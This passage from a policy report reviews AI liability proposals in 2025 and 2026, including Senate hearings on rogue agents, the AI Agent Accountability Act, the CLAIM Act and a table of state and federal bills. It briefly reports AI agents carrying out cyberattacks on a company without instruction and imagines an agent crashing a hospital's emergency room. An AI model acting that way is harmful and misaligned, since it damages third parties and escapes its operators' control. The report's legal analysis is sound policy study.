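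These provisions manage catastrophic risk through regulation, but they could also affect lawsuits. An assessor's finding that a model's risks outweighed its benefits would be strong evidence that releasing it was careless. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a court hearing a negligence claim would examine the decision to release a model. A federal law of this kind would make it easier for a court to do so, if the law left state tort claims in place.

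Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a "duty of care", a phrase from tort law, but they meant something closer to regulation. Their draft would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would have allowed the government to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

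Liability became prominent about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, at a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. Hawley imagined an agent that crashed a hospital's emergency room and said that "the people who made it" should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when AI-related cyber incidents cause death or serious physical injury (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

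Hawley's own bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, was more cautious. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents were capable of it. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that would recklessly cause damage.

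Current hacking law fits such cases poorly. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack anyone. A lawyer Johnson interviewed thought that companies could not plead ignorance after several such incidents. The statute lets some victims sue, but it expressly bars suits over negligent software design. Congress would have to change that before the hospital could use the statute against a careless developer.

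Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill. It would create liability for cyberattacks, including catastrophic ones, but not for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Its standard for developers is essentially negligence, which already applies under state law, so the bill would mainly add the threat of prosecution and a uniform federal rule. According to 葉, it does not require insurance.

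Few of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee showed enthusiasm for new liability. According to Roll Call, most of them stressed competition with China, as Ted Cruz had when he opposed Hawley's bill in 2023, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. Congress was now taking liability seriously, but it was still neither party's first choice.

A week later Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service). Members of Congress publish such drafts to collect comments before they introduce a bill. The act would make it easier for third parties, such as the hospital, to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published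 a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### The Trump administration's reliance on existing law

President Trump's administration came to favour liability as an alternative to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought existing liability law would work better than regulation. Trump also said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand.

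On 29 September, AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, his new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not specify the consequences for failing to do so.

This position merely relies on liability. A government that wanted lawsuits to keep frontier AI safe would have good reason to settle who is responsible when an agent misbehaves, and reason to require insurance. Eastland found that legal experts doubted whether existing law was strong enough. The administration's December 2025 order, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, might discourage states from filling the gaps.

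The Biden administration hardly mentioned liability in its 2023 AI measures. By October 2026 the Trump administration presented liability as a main safeguard, but a hospital harmed by AI still had to rely on much the same state tort law as in 2023.

### Insurance and near-miss damages

No law in force by early December 2026 appears to require frontier developers to hold liability insurance or to allow punitive damages for near misses. SB 53, the RAISE Act, AB 316 and SB 243 do neither. The leading bills also contained neither measure, though SB 1047 came closest to punishing near misses, with its penalties for imminent threats and its ordinary punitive damages.

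Legislators have required insurance for at least one use of AI. Since 2012 California law has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to have $5 million of insurance, a bond or proof that they can insure themselves. The state requires nothing similar of a company whose model might help someone make a pathogen. Crashes are familiar and their cost is fairly easy to estimate, and this contrast supports the view that the risks of frontier AI were too poorly understood to insure. But a legislature could have chosen a modest figure for frontier developers too, since specialist insurers already offered up to $50 million per customer.

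### How the predictions fared

The table gives the main measures, what each would do to liability, and the latest stage each is known to have reached.

| Measure | Effect on liability | Catastrophic harm | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Creates a duty of care that the state enforces | Covered | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Rely on existing liability, add disclosure and fines | Covered by disclosure only | Law, 2025 |
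| AB 316, California | Clarifies that autonomy is no defence | Covered | Law, 2025 |
| SB 243, California | Creates a right to sue over companion chatbots | Not covered | Law, 2025 |
| Rhode Island bill | Creates strict liability to non-users | Covered, except most misuse | Failed in the 2025 session |
| AI LEAD Act | Creates federal product liability | Covered if the system was defective | Senate committee, 2025 |
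| SB 3444, Illinois | Limits liability | Covered by the shield | Before the legislature, April 2026 |
| SB 3261, Illinois | Creates liability for harm to children | Covered by reporting only | Before the legislature, April 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Creates strict liability | Covered | Model bill, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly adds audits and reporting | Covered by regulation | House text, July 2026 |
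| AI Agent Accountability Act | Creates federal civil and criminal liability | Cyberattacks only | Introduced by October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes suits by third parties easier | Harm by AI agents | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

Fuller drafting helped somewhat. SB 1047 got much further than SB 294, and the two liability measures that California enacted were short and clear. But the most carefully detailed proposals made the least progress. By late 2026, Weil's method for near misses and Trout's plan for compulsory insurance had both been published for about two years or more, and neither had appeared in a major bill. Some of their details were still unresolved, so immaturity may partly explain this, but their lack of progress suggests that publishing a detailed proposal was far from enough.

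The prediction about politics was rather more accurate. Newsom vetoed a bill with liability and signed one without it, New York legislators weakened their bill to get it signed, and Brazil's senators removed a clear strict-liability rule. But California did pass liability for smaller harms, so officials did not oppose all liability.

Events also explain the timing of the federal bills better than scholarship does. The AI LEAD Act followed the parents' testimony within weeks, and Hawley and Murphy acted after the attacks by AI agents. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also links the new proposals in Congress to those attacks. In 2023, Ohm could already have argued for applying old liability principles to new technology, but he could not have cited an attack by about 700 agents on a real company.

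The change of 2026 cannot be credited to politics alone, because incidents also supplied evidence that earlier proposals had lacked about how agents cause harm and which precautions their developers had skipped. A court is more likely to consider a break-in foreseeable after several have happened, and an insurer has slightly more data for setting a price. Lawsuits also provided evidence, by showing that victims could use existing law, and added political pressure, by giving companies a stronger reason to seek a liability shield.

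Incidents also did not produce agreement on what to do. In the European Union, lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive AI liability rules (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the United States, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and were preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any federal bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto a bill like the CLAIM Act, but if the new Congress quickly passes one with few changes to the text, that would be good evidence that a lack of votes was a bigger obstacle than drafting.
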